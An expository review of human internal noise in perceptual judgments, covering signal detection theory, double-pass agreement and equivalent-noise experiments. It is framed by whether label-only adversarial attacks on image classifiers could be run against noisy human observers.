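# Response noise in human observers and the cost of optimizing stimuli against them

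## Searching for a stimulus when the observer answers inconsistently

In a typical threshold experiment, where the task is hard enough that people often get it wrong, an observer who goes through the same trials twice gives the same answer both times on only about three trials in four. Random button presses would match on half the trials. The images or sounds are identical both times, so the inconsistency must come from the observer. Psychologists call this variability internal noise.

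Internal noise makes it harder to find, by trial and error, a stimulus that changes a person's judgment. Machine learning researchers routinely run such searches against neural networks, and usually succeed. With a person, the same procedure has to rely on answers that might have been different a minute later.

### Adversarial examples and iterative search

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with very little alteration. In the standard illustration, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for the eye to detect. The change does not have to be invisible, though. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited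 Humans* that requiring invisibility would make adversarial examples for humans impossible, because changing a person's classification means changing what the person perceives. They count an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label that people give the unaltered image, and they keep the alteration small enough that the true class should stay the same.

Attackers find these inputs by iterative optimization. They start from an image, propose a change, observe the response, keep the change or adjust it, and repeat. Attacks differ mainly in what the response contains.

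In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute its gradient, which gives how fast the network's error would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and one computation gives the gradient for all of them. The simplest attack of this type, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every number once by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error (*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, 2026). Projected gradient descent takes many steps and, after each one, moves the image back within a permitted distance of the original.

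In a label-only attack, the attacker submits an input (a query) and sees only the class that the network chooses. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the first effective method for this setting on complex natural images, the Boundary Attack. It starts with an image that the network already misclassifies and proposes small random steps, keeping each step only if the image is still misclassified. Over many queries, the image moves toward the original photograph while staying just on the wrong side of the category boundary. This boundary is the set of stimuli to which a classifier or an observer gives either of two answers equally often. On standard vision tasks, the final alterations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. The label alone is therefore enough if the attacker can make many queries and the network gives the same label whenever an image is repeated.

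### What a person returns

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgment, and Elsayed and colleagues note that the usual attacks do not seem applicable to humans without the kind of access to the brain that attackers have to a model. Label-only attacks look more promising because they need only the observer's decisions. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) notes that they can target anything an attacker can query often enough, "in principle, even humans." But it also reports that these attacks typically assume the same input always receives the same label, and that randomly changing one label in 20 is enough to make the leading ones fail. Human observers near threshold are noisier than that. If every trial were equally noisy, agreement between repeated answers on three trials in four would correspond to a random reversal of about one answer in seven.

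Many label-only attacks use binary search to locate the boundary, and a single wrong answer can make the search fail. On a line of images that runs from a clear cat to a clear dog, the attacker asks about the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeats this on the remaining half. Ten correct answers locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line. If the first answer is wrong, the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary and cannot find it even if the next nine answers are correct.

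People also answer slowly. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, each trial showed a participant one image. It started with a fixation cross that lasted between half a second and a second. The image then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which cut short the visual processing of the image. The participant had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog," and the next trial began only after that window closed, even if the answer came early. Each two-way choice therefore took more than three seconds, which allows roughly 1,100 choices an hour without a break. A day of these choices would provide less information than a white-box attacker gets from one gradient, and participants completed only between 140 and 950 trials each.

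### Signal detection theory

The standard model of such choices is signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers have used since the 1950s. It assumes that the observer reduces the evidence on each trial to a single internal number, the decision variable, and answers "yes, the signal is there" if that number is above a cutoff, the criterion, and "no" if it is below. The decision variable varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus is fixed. The model usually assumes that it follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with a higher mean when the signal is present than when it is absent but the same standard deviation in both cases.

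Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means divided by that standard deviation. Heeger's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, summarize it as "separation / spread." Strengthening the signal and reducing the observer's noise therefore both raise d′. The criterion is separate from sensitivity. Two radiologists with equal training can extract the same information from a scan and still differ in how often they report a tumor, because one fears missing a cancer and the other fears unnecessary surgery.

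A small example, with figures from Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, shows how an experimenter gets from answers to d′. Suppose that 60 trials contain a signal, say a faint face in visual static, and 60 contain static alone. The observer says "yes" on 47 of the signal trials, a hit rate of 0.783, and on 21 of the others, a false-alarm rate of 0.35. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. Then

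d′ = z(0.783) − z(0.35) = 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.17

and the criterion lies 0.385 standard deviations above the mean for static alone.

The psychometric function extends this from one signal strength to a whole range: it gives the probability of a response at each strength of the stimulus. For yes/no answers, *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* gives it as

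P(yes) = 1 − G(λ − d′)

where G is the cumulative bell curve and λ is the criterion. The table below applies the formula to Landy's observer. It assumes, for simplicity, that d′ grows in proportion to the strength of the signal and that all of the variability is internal. The last column gives the chance that two presentations of the same stimulus draw the same answer.

| Signal strength (1 = the face in the example) | d′ | Probability of "yes" | Chance of the same answer twice |
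|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 55% |
| 0.33 | 0.39 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 58% | 51% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 78% | 66% |
| 2 | 2.34 | 97% | 95% |

The observer's category boundary lies at a third of the original strength, where the answers are no more repeatable than coin flips. At double strength, the same observer, with the same internal noise, is almost perfectly consistent. This is a problem for a search that uses only labels, because most of its effort goes into stimuli near the boundary. If a change there raises the decision variable by a tenth of a standard deviation, the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 54%. An experimenter who collects one answer to each version and breaks ties with a coin flip will pick the better version about 52% of the time.

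Inconsistency on about one trial in four is thus a feature of hard judgments, and experimenters often make judgments hard on purpose. Elsayed and colleagues showed their images briefly to keep accuracy below ceiling, so that small effects would be visible. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, gave six observers 6,020 trials each and kept adjusting the contrast of a faint striped patch to hold d′ between 1.2 and 1.8. Answers are more consistent when the stimuli are easier. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 people categorized images generated to make pairs of neural networks disagree. The networks' predictions matched the human answers at about chance, but other viewers' answers to the same image predicted a single person's answer very well,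 which could not have happened if people had answered largely at random. An optimizer will therefore get inconsistent answers while it is still searching for a strong stimulus, and consistent answers once it has found one.

Many experiments use two-alternative forced choice instead of yes/no answers. Each trial contains two stimuli, side by side or one after the other, and the observer picks the one with the signal. The best strategy is to choose whichever produced the larger internal response, so the observer's willingness to say "yes" doesn't affect the answer. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct in this task. Some bias remains because people often favor the first or the second interval, as Landy notes. Some authors also use the name for a task with one stimulus and two labels, such as the cat-or-dog judgment above. In that task, the criterion still affects the answer, and a drift in it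 can look like an effect of the stimulus.

### Showing the same stimulus again

Part of the spread in the decision variable can come from external noise, which is random variation that the experimenter puts into the stimulus, such as a fresh pattern of static on every trial. Internal noise arises in the observer. Heeger imagines a radiologist whose tumor-detecting neurons fire 10 times a second after one glance at a scan and 40 times a second after another glance at the same scan. Brain rhythms appear to contribute to internal noise. Pilipenko and colleagues found that answers to identical stimuli matched one or two percentage points more often when both presentations fell in a favorable phase of the observer's alpha rhythm, an oscillation of about ten cycles a second.

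The distinction becomes exact once a stimulus appears twice. White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, write the decision variable on the two occasions as

D₁ = V + W₁ and D₂ = V + W₂

V is the contribution of the stimulus, which is the same on both presentations, and W is internal noise, which takes a new random value each time. If V and W are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the decision variable. Landy's observer could have a d′ of 1.17 whether the spread came from V or from W. On a second run of the same 120 trials, the observer would repeat every answer if all of the spread came from V, but only about 60% of the answers if all of it came from W. An experimenter who knows only d′ has to run the same trials again to tell these cases apart.

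Averaging responses over repetitions of exactly the same stimulus shrinks the contribution of W and leaves V unchanged, so it reveals how the observer tends to judge that particular image. A new stimulus of the same kind changes both V and W. Conventional experiments often present each stimulus hundreds of times, whereas White and Burge had three observers judge 10,000 unique trials, each exactly twice.

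A search has to divide its trials between these two uses. Engineers who optimize noisy functions face the same choice. In explicit averaging, they evaluate one candidate several times. In implicit averaging, they evaluate many similar candidates once each and let the errors cancel. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) reports that both require many evaluations. Theoretical work has favored implicit averaging on simple bowl-shaped functions, but the paper questions whether it suits noisy problems in general. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that taking a majority vote over the same number of repeated queries at every point wastes queries, because some regions are noisier than others or matter more to the outcome. A human participant with time for 1,000 trials might see 1,000 images once each or 50 images 20 times each.

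How many extra trials does internal noise add to a search for a stimulus that changes a person's judgment? The answer also matters for security. Designers of neural networks have tried to protect them by making their responses random, but attackers broke many of these defenses by averaging gradients over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Defenses without randomness also have a poor record. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* describes a re-test of 49 of them, in which a stronger attack found lower robustness than originally reported in all but one case. Human responses are also random, but nobody designed this randomness or can compute its gradients. Does it protect people in a way that added randomness failed to protect neural networks?

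## Experiments that show people the same trials twice

To work out how many extra trials internal noise will require, an experimenter first has to measure the noise. The usual method is the double-pass experiment, in which the observer sees the same set of trials twice and the experimenter counts how often the two answers to each trial match.

### Repeating the trials

*The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) used a simple version of the task. On most trials, two striped patches appeared for 50 milliseconds, one on each side of a fixation cross. Each patch had 13 vertical bars. A computer set the brightness of every bar at random, then brightened the middle bar of one patch. The observer had to say which patch had the brightened bar.

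The random brightness values are external noise. On some trials they make the middle bar of the wrong patch brighter than the target. An observer who compares the two middle bars will then answer incorrectly, and a perfectly consistent observer will make the same mistake if the trial is repeated.

The trials came in blocks of 50. The first 25 were new, and the other 25 repeated exactly the same stimuli in shuffled order. Researchers can use blocks like these to measure the percentage of correct answers and the agreement (A), which is the fraction of repeated trials on which the observer gave the same answer both times.

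The first pass should not affect answers on the second. Agreement between passes will be too high if observers remember a stimulus and repeat their earlier answer, and too low if they learn from the first pass and change their answers. Shuffling the trials and delaying the second pass both help. In *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri, 2012), most participants saw the repeated trials several weeks and more than 20,000 other trials later. For *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* (2025), Kuuramo and Kurki repeated trials within the same block and checked whether performance had changed. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.35 on the first pass and 1.38 on the second, a difference well within what chance would produce.

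### From agreement to the noise ratio

In the model from the previous section, the decision variable is V + W, where V is the stimulus's contribution and W is the internal noise. The noise ratio, r, is the standard deviation of W divided by that of V. When r is 1, the internal noise and the stimulus contribute equally to the variability of the decision variable.

If V has a variance of 1, then W has a variance of r², and the total is 1 + r². Only V carries over from one pass to the other, so the correlation between the two decision variables is

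ρ = 1 / (1 + r²)

The experimenter cannot observe the decision variable and sees only which side of the criterion it fell on. When the stimuli contain no signal and the observer has no bias, both answers are equally likely, and the agreement is

A = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

For r = 1.3, ρ is 1/2.69, or 0.37. Its arcsine is 0.38, and dividing by π gives 0.12, so A is about 62%.

Most experiments do contain a signal, which raises agreement even if r stays the same. At 75% correct, an observer with an r of 1.3 would agree with themselves on about 71% of trials. Much of this agreement doesn't reflect the noise, because two independent answers, each with a 75% chance of being correct, would match 62.5% of the time (both right on 56.25% of trials and both wrong on 6.25%). The experimenter therefore needs percent correct as well as agreement, and uses a computer to find the signal strength and r with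 which the model best reproduces both.

The table shows the agreement that the model gives for an unbiased observer.

| Noise ratio r | Correlation between passes | Agreement with no signal | Agreement at 75% correct | Agreement at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 80% | 84% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 72% | 78% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 67% | 74% | 86% |
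| 1.35 | 0.35 | 62% | 70% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| All variability internal | 0 | 50% | 62.5% | 82% |

Easy tasks are poorly suited to measuring r. Increasing r from 0.5 to 2 lowers agreement by only 8 percentage points at 90% correct, compared with 17 points at 75% correct.

Even at 75% correct, a single estimate is imprecise. If an observer's true r is 1.35 and the experimenter has 300 pairs of repeated trials, agreement should be about 70%. Sampling error will often move that figure up or down by two or three percentage points, and the estimate of r could then be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.8. More trials and more observers narrow the range. Diependaele and colleagues give the precision as 10 to 20%, depending on the amount of data. They add that experiments with more than two passes have found values in the same range, so stopping at two does not seem to bias the result.

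### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the observer forms one internal value for each of the two stimuli and chooses the stimulus with the larger value. It also assumes that internal noise is added to the decision variable after all processing of the stimulus. Neri does not take this second assumption literally, and allows noise to arise at many points between the eye and the button press, as long as its total effect resembles noise added at the end.

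Other assumptions matter less. Replacing the bell curve with another plausible shape changes the estimates by less than a realistic experiment could detect. Observers may prefer one side of the screen, but in Neri's data these preferences were small and roughly canceled out across observers. When he recalculated r with a model that allowed for them, the new estimates correlated at about 0.8 with the old ones and led to the same conclusions. Bias matters more in yes/no tasks. Diependaele and colleagues used equations that include it because their participants leaned toward one of the two answers.

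The method can also fail in a different way if the observer's attention comes and goes. Someone who answered correctly whenever they were paying attention and guessed the rest of the time would give inconsistent answers, but r would be the wrong description of them, because the particular pattern of external noise would have no effect. Such lapses would make agreement equal to the figure for independent answers, which depends only on percent correct. In *Quantitative assessment of intrinsic noise for visually guided behaviour in zebrafish*, Spilioti, Vargesson and Neri had to rule this out for fish, which chose between two animated shoals by swimming toward one of them. Agreement was reliably above that figure at only one of the three levels of external noise, relative to the signal, that they tested. In people, agreement of 70% or more at 75% correct is well above the 62.5% that lapses alone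 would produce.

The fish experiment also included a condition without external noise, where agreement was very close to the figure for independent answers, as the model predicts. If every trial presents the same stimulus, V is constant and r has no meaning. A double-pass experiment therefore needs stimuli that differ in ways that affect the decision, and it measures r relative to those differences. An observer with the same internal noise would have a higher r if the stimuli varied less. In practice, r often stays about the same when the experimenter strengthens the external noise, which implies that internal noise grows with it. The equivalent-noise experiments in the next section separate this induced noise from the internal noise that stays constant.

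### Measurements near threshold

In *Consistency of auditory detection judgments*, Green (1964) was the first to stress how much of the variability in listeners' answers comes from the listeners themselves. He put r at about 1. In *Visual signal detection: IV. Observer inconsistency*, Burgess and Colborne (1988) developed the method of combining agreement with percent correct. They found an r of about 0.75 for a simple visual detection task, rising to about 1.3 when the signal was weak. In *Signal but not noise changes with perceptual learning*, Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) showed observers faces in strong visual noise and had them choose among ten answers. Their figures for accuracy and agreement correspond to an r of about 1.1.

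Listeners are more consistent about some sounds than others. Nixon and Bell (1971), in *Reliability of Ratings in an Auditory Signal‐Detection Experiment*, played the same 100 recordings to four listeners on ten occasions. Half contained only noise, and half contained noise and a faint tone. The listeners rated the recordings with a tone more reliably than those without one, and were quite consistent about some individual recordings.

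The broadest survey of double-pass results, published in 2010, covered 20 data sets from 40 participants. The tasks included hearing a burst of sound through headphones, telling apart details of natural scenes, and judging moving dots, colored targets and stereoscopic depth. Participants chose among two, four or eight alternatives, or answered yes or no. In every experiment, the second half of a 100-trial block repeated the first half in shuffled order, and the participants did not notice.

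The survey's 419 usable estimates of r had a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.75. In the average task, therefore, the observer contributed more variability than the external noise did. The distribution had a long tail of high values, so averaging the logarithms of the estimates gives a slightly lower typical value of about 1.2. Average sensitivity was close to a d′ of 1 because the experimenters had chosen signal strengths to keep most participants at about 75% correct.

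The mean of 1.35 is well above the 0.75 that Burgess and Colborne reported, but the results do not conflict. In the three data sets most like the earlier experiment, which had simple, static targets defined by brightness, r was between 0.8 and 0.9. Natural scenes gave 1.3 to 1.4, sounds 1.7 and stereoscopic stimuli 1.9. Some of the highest values came from stereoscopic tasks with simple bars or dots, so these differences do not show that more complex judgments are noisier. The number of alternatives made little difference, with averages of 1.3 for two, 1.2 for four and 1.4 for eight.

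The survey left out about 11% of the original estimates because they fell below 0.2 or above 5, where the method becomes unreliable. Including them raises mean r to 1.8. The excluded estimates rested on fewer trials, about 400 on average compared with 570 for the others, but small samples do not appear to have inflated the mean. With all estimates included, the fifth with the fewest trials had a mean of about 1.7, and the fifth with the most trials had a mean of about 1.9.

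The survey is narrow because all 20 data sets came from one research program that used external noise as its main tool, and many of the 419 estimates came from the same people. It shows that r is usually around 1 in such tasks and that values of 2 are not unusual, but it cannot provide a single figure for human internal noise in general.

Internal noise can also depend on image contrast. Neri varied the contrast of striped patches eightfold while holding the ratio of signal to external noise at fixed levels, and r was higher at low contrast.

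### Natural images, words and faces

In the experiments above, external noise was mostly artificial, such as random bars or static. Natural images vary without added noise. Two surfaces moving at the same speed can look very different, and some of those differences mislead the observer.

In *Predicting the Partition of Behavioral Variability in Speed Perception with Naturalistic Stimuli*, Chin and Burge (2020) made movies by moving patches of photographs behind a small opening. Three observers watched two quarter-second movies per trial and chose the faster one. Each observer completed 3,500 different trials and then repeated them. The correlations between passes were 0.45, 0.43 and 0.18, which correspond to noise ratios of about 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1.

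Chin and Burge also asked whether the observers' errors came only from noise. They compared the observers with a program they built to estimate speed as accurately as the images allow. Efficiency, the square of the ratio between human and ideal d′, was 0.43, 0.41 and 0.17 for the three observers. If people process the images as well as the program does and then add noise, efficiency should equal the correlation between passes. If they consistently relied on the wrong features, their errors would recur on the second pass, and the correlation would be higher than the efficiency. The two nearly matched, so internal noise accounted for almost all of the gap between human and ideal performance in this task.

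In White and Burge's stereo-depth experiments, observers saw two small patches of natural scenes on each trial and judged whether the second was nearer or farther than the first. For the observer whose results they show in detail, the correlation between passes averaged about 0.5, or an r of 1. The researchers compared nearly flat patches with patches whose depth varied from point to point. Judgments of the uneven patches were harder but more repeatable, because uneven depth pushed observers toward particular errors on particular images, and they made many of the same errors the second time. When White and Burge removed the depth variation by showing both eyes essentially the same picture, performance improved but the correlation fell.

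In a search for stimuli that people misjudge, low accuracy can come from errors that recur when a trial is repeated or from errors that do not, and only the recurring errors are due to the stimulus. In White and Burge's data, the recurring errors were also similar across observers. About 80% of the variation between observers in the first experiment came from differences in internal noise. However, both natural-image studies had only three observers, two of whom were authors.

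Diependaele and colleagues applied the method to a task in which the stimuli were easy to see. Participants in a large Dutch project saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a real word. The letters stayed on the screen until the participant answered, usually for up to a second and a half. Each of 39 participants saw one block of 500 strings twice. The external variation is in how wordlike the strings are, since some non-words closely resemble words and some real words are so rare that they look invented.

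Participants gave the same answer both times on 83% of trials, with a typical correlation of about r = 0.6. Agreement was 90% for non-words and 76% for words, and rare words explain most of the difference. For the rarest words, agreement was close to 50%, so the answers were hardly more consistent than coin flips, even though every letter was legible. Researchers in this field had generally treated a correct answer as proof that the participant knew the word. Response times were even less repeatable, with only 8% of the variance in the times on one pass predictable from the times on the other.

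Internal noise can also build up while a person waits to answer. Kuuramo and Kurki showed 20 participants a face for a quarter of a second, then a second face after a delay of one or four seconds, and asked whether the two were the same person. The faces were blends of photographs of two people, with random proportions set separately for the eyes, the mouth and five other features, and these proportions served as external noise. The noise ratio rose from 0.90 after one second to 1.33 after four, while d′ fell from 1.54 to 1.18. The participants relied on the same features after both delays, mainly the eyes, so their memories had become noisier without changing in content.

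### A ceiling on predicting single answers

Agreement also limits how well any model can predict a person's individual answers. Even a perfect model of the observer cannot know what value the internal noise will take on the next trial. For a choice between two answers, the success rate of the best possible model lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Two extreme cases, both with 75% agreement, show where these bounds come from. In the first, the observer is certain on half of the trials and guesses at random on the other half. The best model gets all of the certain trials and half of the guesses right, which is 75% overall. In the second, every trial is equally uncertain, and the observer gives their more common answer to each stimulus 85% of the time. A model that always predicts the more common answer is right on 85% of trials. The true ceiling depends on how the uncertainty is spread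 across the stimuli, which we cannot determine from two passes alone.

The ceiling was between 70% and 84% for the tasks in the 2010 survey and between 83% and 91% for the word judgments. Researchers need these figures to interpret tests of vision models, because a model that matches only 75% of an observer's answers could be as good as any model can get. *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* uses the two bounds to compare each model's agreement with an observer to the observer's agreement with themselves. The ceiling applies only to predictions of single answers. A model can do much better at predicting how often a person will choose each answer over many repetitions.

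### Clear images

Most of these experiments used difficult stimuli with visible external noise, because the method works best under those conditions. Their results do not describe how people judge whether a clear photograph shows a dog or a cat.

A strong signal makes answers more consistent even if internal noise stays the same, as the previous section showed. The noise ratio, r, might also fall when images are clear, but the 2010 survey found no correlation between d′ and r. In one of its experiments, r stayed the same when the signal varied from half to twice its threshold strength, although agreement changed a great deal. Diependaele and colleagues did find lower noise ratios in their more accurate participants. When they extended this trend down to a d′ of 1, the predicted r was within the survey's range. They suggest the survey may have missed the relationship because most of its d′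 values were below 2, whereas most of theirs were above 2. Nobody has yet established which pattern holds for ordinary images.

Data on how consistently people recognize ordinary objects are scarce but suggest very high agreement. In *The Cologne Picture Naming Test for Language Mapping and Monitoring (CoNaT)*, healthy people named 100 clear black-and-white drawings in two separate runs. They recognized 97.9% of the objects in the first run and 98.3% in the second. Even if no failure in the first run had recurred in the second, people would have recognized the same object both times in about 96% of cases. The researchers' measure of naming reproducibility was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The test does not yield an r because it had no controlled external variation and almost everyone was right almost every time. It also used drawings that the researchers wanted people to recognize, so its results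 are weak evidence about images partway between two categories.

People can give inconsistent answers about a clear picture if the judgment is hard. In *Can we trust naked eye assessments of the capillary refill test*, hospital staff watched films of a common clinical test, in which someone presses on a patient's skin and sees how quickly the color returns. Three of the films appeared twice without the viewers' knowledge. Depending on the film, only 13 to 27% of the doctors and 26 to 53% of the nurses gave the same number of seconds both times. These percentages cannot be compared with agreement on a two-way choice, because the viewers could give many different answers. The answers varied even though the researchers had added no noise to the films and the doctors make this assessment in their daily work.

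## Experiments that add noise to the stimulus

A double-pass experiment measures internal noise only relative to the variation among the stimuli. To learn how large a change to an image must be before an observer can distinguish it from internal noise, an experimenter needs to express the noise in the same units as the image. The equivalent-noise method does this. Vision researchers borrowed it from electrical engineers, who measure an amplifier's internal noise by adding known amounts of noise to the input and finding how much it takes to change the output.

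### The threshold curve

The experimenter shows a faint target, often a small patch of stripes, and varies its contrast, which is how far the light and dark bars depart from the average brightness. The threshold is the contrast at which the observer reaches a fixed level of performance, such as 76% correct in a forced choice between two intervals. The experimenter then measures the threshold again with more and more external noise. Weak external noise barely changes the threshold because internal noise is much stronger. Once external noise is the stronger of the two, the threshold rises in proportion to it. *Using Noise to Characterize Vision*, by Allard, Faubert and Pelli, shows this with a picture in which the stripes gain contrast from bottom to top and the noise gains contrast from left to right. The line below which a viewer cannot see the stripes is level on the left and climbs on the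 right.

The curve bends where external noise matches the noise that the observer behaves as if they already had. This amount is the equivalent noise. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, give the curve as

E = (N + N_eq) / J

E is the energy of the target at threshold and is proportional to the target's squared contrast. N is the variance of the external noise per unit of bandwidth, N_eq is the equivalent noise, and J is the observer's efficiency, which is 1 for an ideal observer. People have lower efficiency if they use the wrong parts of the image, for instance by looking only at the bottom half of a pattern.

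Two points on the curve are enough to calculate both J and the equivalent noise. For one of the observers that Legge and colleagues tested, the fitted line gives a threshold energy of 3.4 without noise and 114 with an external noise of 4.43, in the same units. The slope is (114 − 3.4) / 4.43 = 25, so J is 1/25, or 4%. Dividing 3.4 by 25 gives an equivalent noise of about 0.14. The table shows the formula's predictions for this observer.

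| External noise, as a multiple of equivalent noise | Threshold energy | Threshold contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 37 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 341 | 13% |

A threshold measured without added noise cannot separate an observer's equivalent noise from their efficiency. Suppose both start at 1, giving a threshold energy of 1. Doubling the equivalent noise or halving the efficiency would raise the threshold to 2. With an external noise of 10, however, the threshold would be 12 after the first change and 22 after the second. Pelli and Farell (1999) therefore recommend reporting efficiency and equivalent noise instead of the noise-free threshold alone.

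Very little of the equivalent noise comes from the random arrival of photons. Legge and colleagues calculated that this randomness would account for less than a two-thousandth of the equivalent noise in the example above.

### Constant and induced noise

*On Observer Internal Noise* (Burgess, 1986) divides internal noise into two parts. Constant noise depends on the brightness of the display but not on the external noise on the screen. Induced noise is proportional to the external noise and becomes the larger part once the external noise is easy to see.

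Burgess found evidence for induced noise by putting the same sample of external noise in both alternatives of a forced choice. An observer who compares the two should then be able to cancel the external noise. But Eckstein (1997) reports that d′ improved by a factor of only 1.63 over the usual arrangement with two different samples. Burgess concluded that the external noise had induced further noise in the observer, which differed between the alternatives and so did not cancel. If constant noise was negligible, this improvement implies that the standard deviation of the induced noise was about 0.78 times that of the external noise. This ratio is within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that Burgess and Colborne needed to explain their own data.

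Induced noise has little effect on where the threshold curve bends. Gold, Sekuler and Bennett (2004), in *Characterizing perceptual learning with external noise*, show why by adding a term for it to the linear formula. If induced noise has m times the variance of all the other noise, and we ignore any noise that the target itself induces, the formula becomes

E = (1 + m)(N + N_eq) / J

The factor 1 + m raises the whole curve without moving its bend, so an experimenter who fits the original formula will get the right equivalent noise but an efficiency that is too low. If only the external noise induces further noise, the fitted equivalent noise would also be too low, by about a third when the standard deviation of the induced noise is 0.75 times that of the external noise.

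When the external noise is strong, double-pass experiments mainly measure induced noise, because constant noise is then too small to cause much of the inconsistency between passes. Gold and colleagues used both methods on people learning to identify unfamiliar patterns. Practice lowered thresholds by as much as a factor of 14, but internal noise hardly changed.

Conrey and Gold (2009), in *Pattern recognition in correlated and uncorrelated noise*, found a case where constant noise could not explain human performance. Their four observers did far worse than an ideal observer when the external noise consisted mostly of fine detail. A simulated observer that was ideal except for the constant noise measured in people had thresholds close to ideal. Adding induced noise as strong as the external noise to the simulation reproduced much of the human pattern, but the simulated observer still outperformed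 people in ordinary white noise, in which every pixel varies independently.

### When the noise hides the signal in another way

The linear formula assumes that d′ grows in proportion to contrast. Lu and Dosher (1999), in *Characterizing human perceptual inefficiencies with equivalent internal noise*, tested this assumption by measuring thresholds at three levels of accuracy. Under the linear model, going from 75% to 85% correct should take 54% more contrast at every level of external noise. Their three observers judged which way a striped patch was tilted and needed only 20 to 24% more. Lu and Dosher's alternative, the perceptual template model, adds a nonlinear response to contrast and internal noise that grows with the stimulus.

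Baker and Meese (2012), in *Zero-dimensional noise*, offered a different explanation. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular stripe widths and orientations, and they inhibit neighbors with other preferences. White noise contains every width and orientation. When Baker and Meese passed it through filters resembling the mechanisms that might detect their target, 92 to 98% of its contrast was lost. White noise would therefore add little variability to the mechanism that detects the target, but it would excite many others that suppress it. In a gain-control model, the response to a target of contrast C is

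response = C^p / (Z + C^q + X) + internal noise

X is the activity of the other mechanisms, Z is a constant that lowers the response to weak stimuli, and p and q are usually about 2.4 and 2. A large X weakens the signal without adding noise.

To avoid this suppression, Baker and Meese used contrast jitter. Each interval contained a copy of the target pattern at a random contrast that averaged zero, and negative values swapped the light and dark bars. The observer had to choose the interval with the brighter central bar. Jitter puts all the external noise into the mechanism that detects the target. It took eight times as much contrast with pixel noise as with jitter to raise thresholds by the same factor of four. Baker and Meese then compared the two at these matched levels.

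In a double-pass test, observers' answers were much more consistent between passes with jitter than with pixel noise. The results implied a noise ratio (r) of between about 0.25 and 0.5 for jitter, compared with about 1 for pixel noise. When the identical-noise test was repeated, using the same sample in both intervals lowered thresholds by a factor of about 2.3 with jitter but only 1.3 with pixel noise. Burgess's account would attribute the remaining effect of the pixel noise to induced noise. Suppression would produce the same result, because the noise weakens the target whatever the other interval contains.

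The last experiment separated these explanations. Observers matched the apparent contrast of a target in noise to that of a target on a plain background. Induced noise should make the target's apparent contrast more variable without changing its average. Jitter had no effect on apparent contrast, but pixel noise reduced it, sometimes by more than half. Suppression must therefore be part of the explanation, although Baker and Meese accept that induced noise may also contribute. They had only two observers, one of whom was an author, but each psychometric function was based on 1,800 trials and both observers showed the same pattern.

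A noise ratio that stays the same as external noise rises is therefore weaker evidence of induced noise than it seemed. Suppression could produce the same result if it limits how much the stimulus moves the decision variable while internal noise stays fixed. The measured value of r would still be correct.

### Comparing the methods on the same people

Gain-control models suggest another way to measure internal noise. In a contrast-discrimination task, both intervals contain the target pattern, but its contrast is slightly higher than the base contrast in one of them. The experimenter finds the smallest detectable increase at several base contrasts. More internal noise raises this threshold at every base contrast. A larger Z, which means lower gain, raises it only at low base contrasts, because C^q is much larger than Z at high contrasts. Fitting the model to the thresholds at all the base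 contrasts therefore gives separate estimates of noise and gain.

In *Individual differences in internal noise are consistent across two measurement techniques*, Vilidaite and Baker (2017) ran all three methods on seven observers. They used contrast jitter as the external noise in both the equivalent-noise and double-pass experiments. They fitted the linear model to the equivalent-noise thresholds and the gain-control model to the discrimination thresholds, and used each to predict the double-pass results without further adjustment. Both models predicted these results reasonably well for most observers when external noise was absent or weak. The gain-control predictions were somewhat closer overall, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 0.14 for the linear model.

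When the external noise was strong, observers were less consistent than either model predicted. Induced noise would cause this, but Vilidaite and Baker point out that other behavior could too. Observers sometimes press the wrong button, favor one interval, or avoid repeating their previous answer. With jitter, they might also forget that a strong pattern with its bars reversed counts as negative.

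The equivalent-noise method did not distinguish well between observers. Efficiency was close to perfect for all seven, as Allard and Faubert had already pointed out for this kind of noise. If everyone's efficiency is the same, the equivalent noise depends only on the threshold without external noise, and the rest of the curve adds no information about the individual. The method also cannot distinguish between noisier responses and lower gain as the cause of a person's high threshold.

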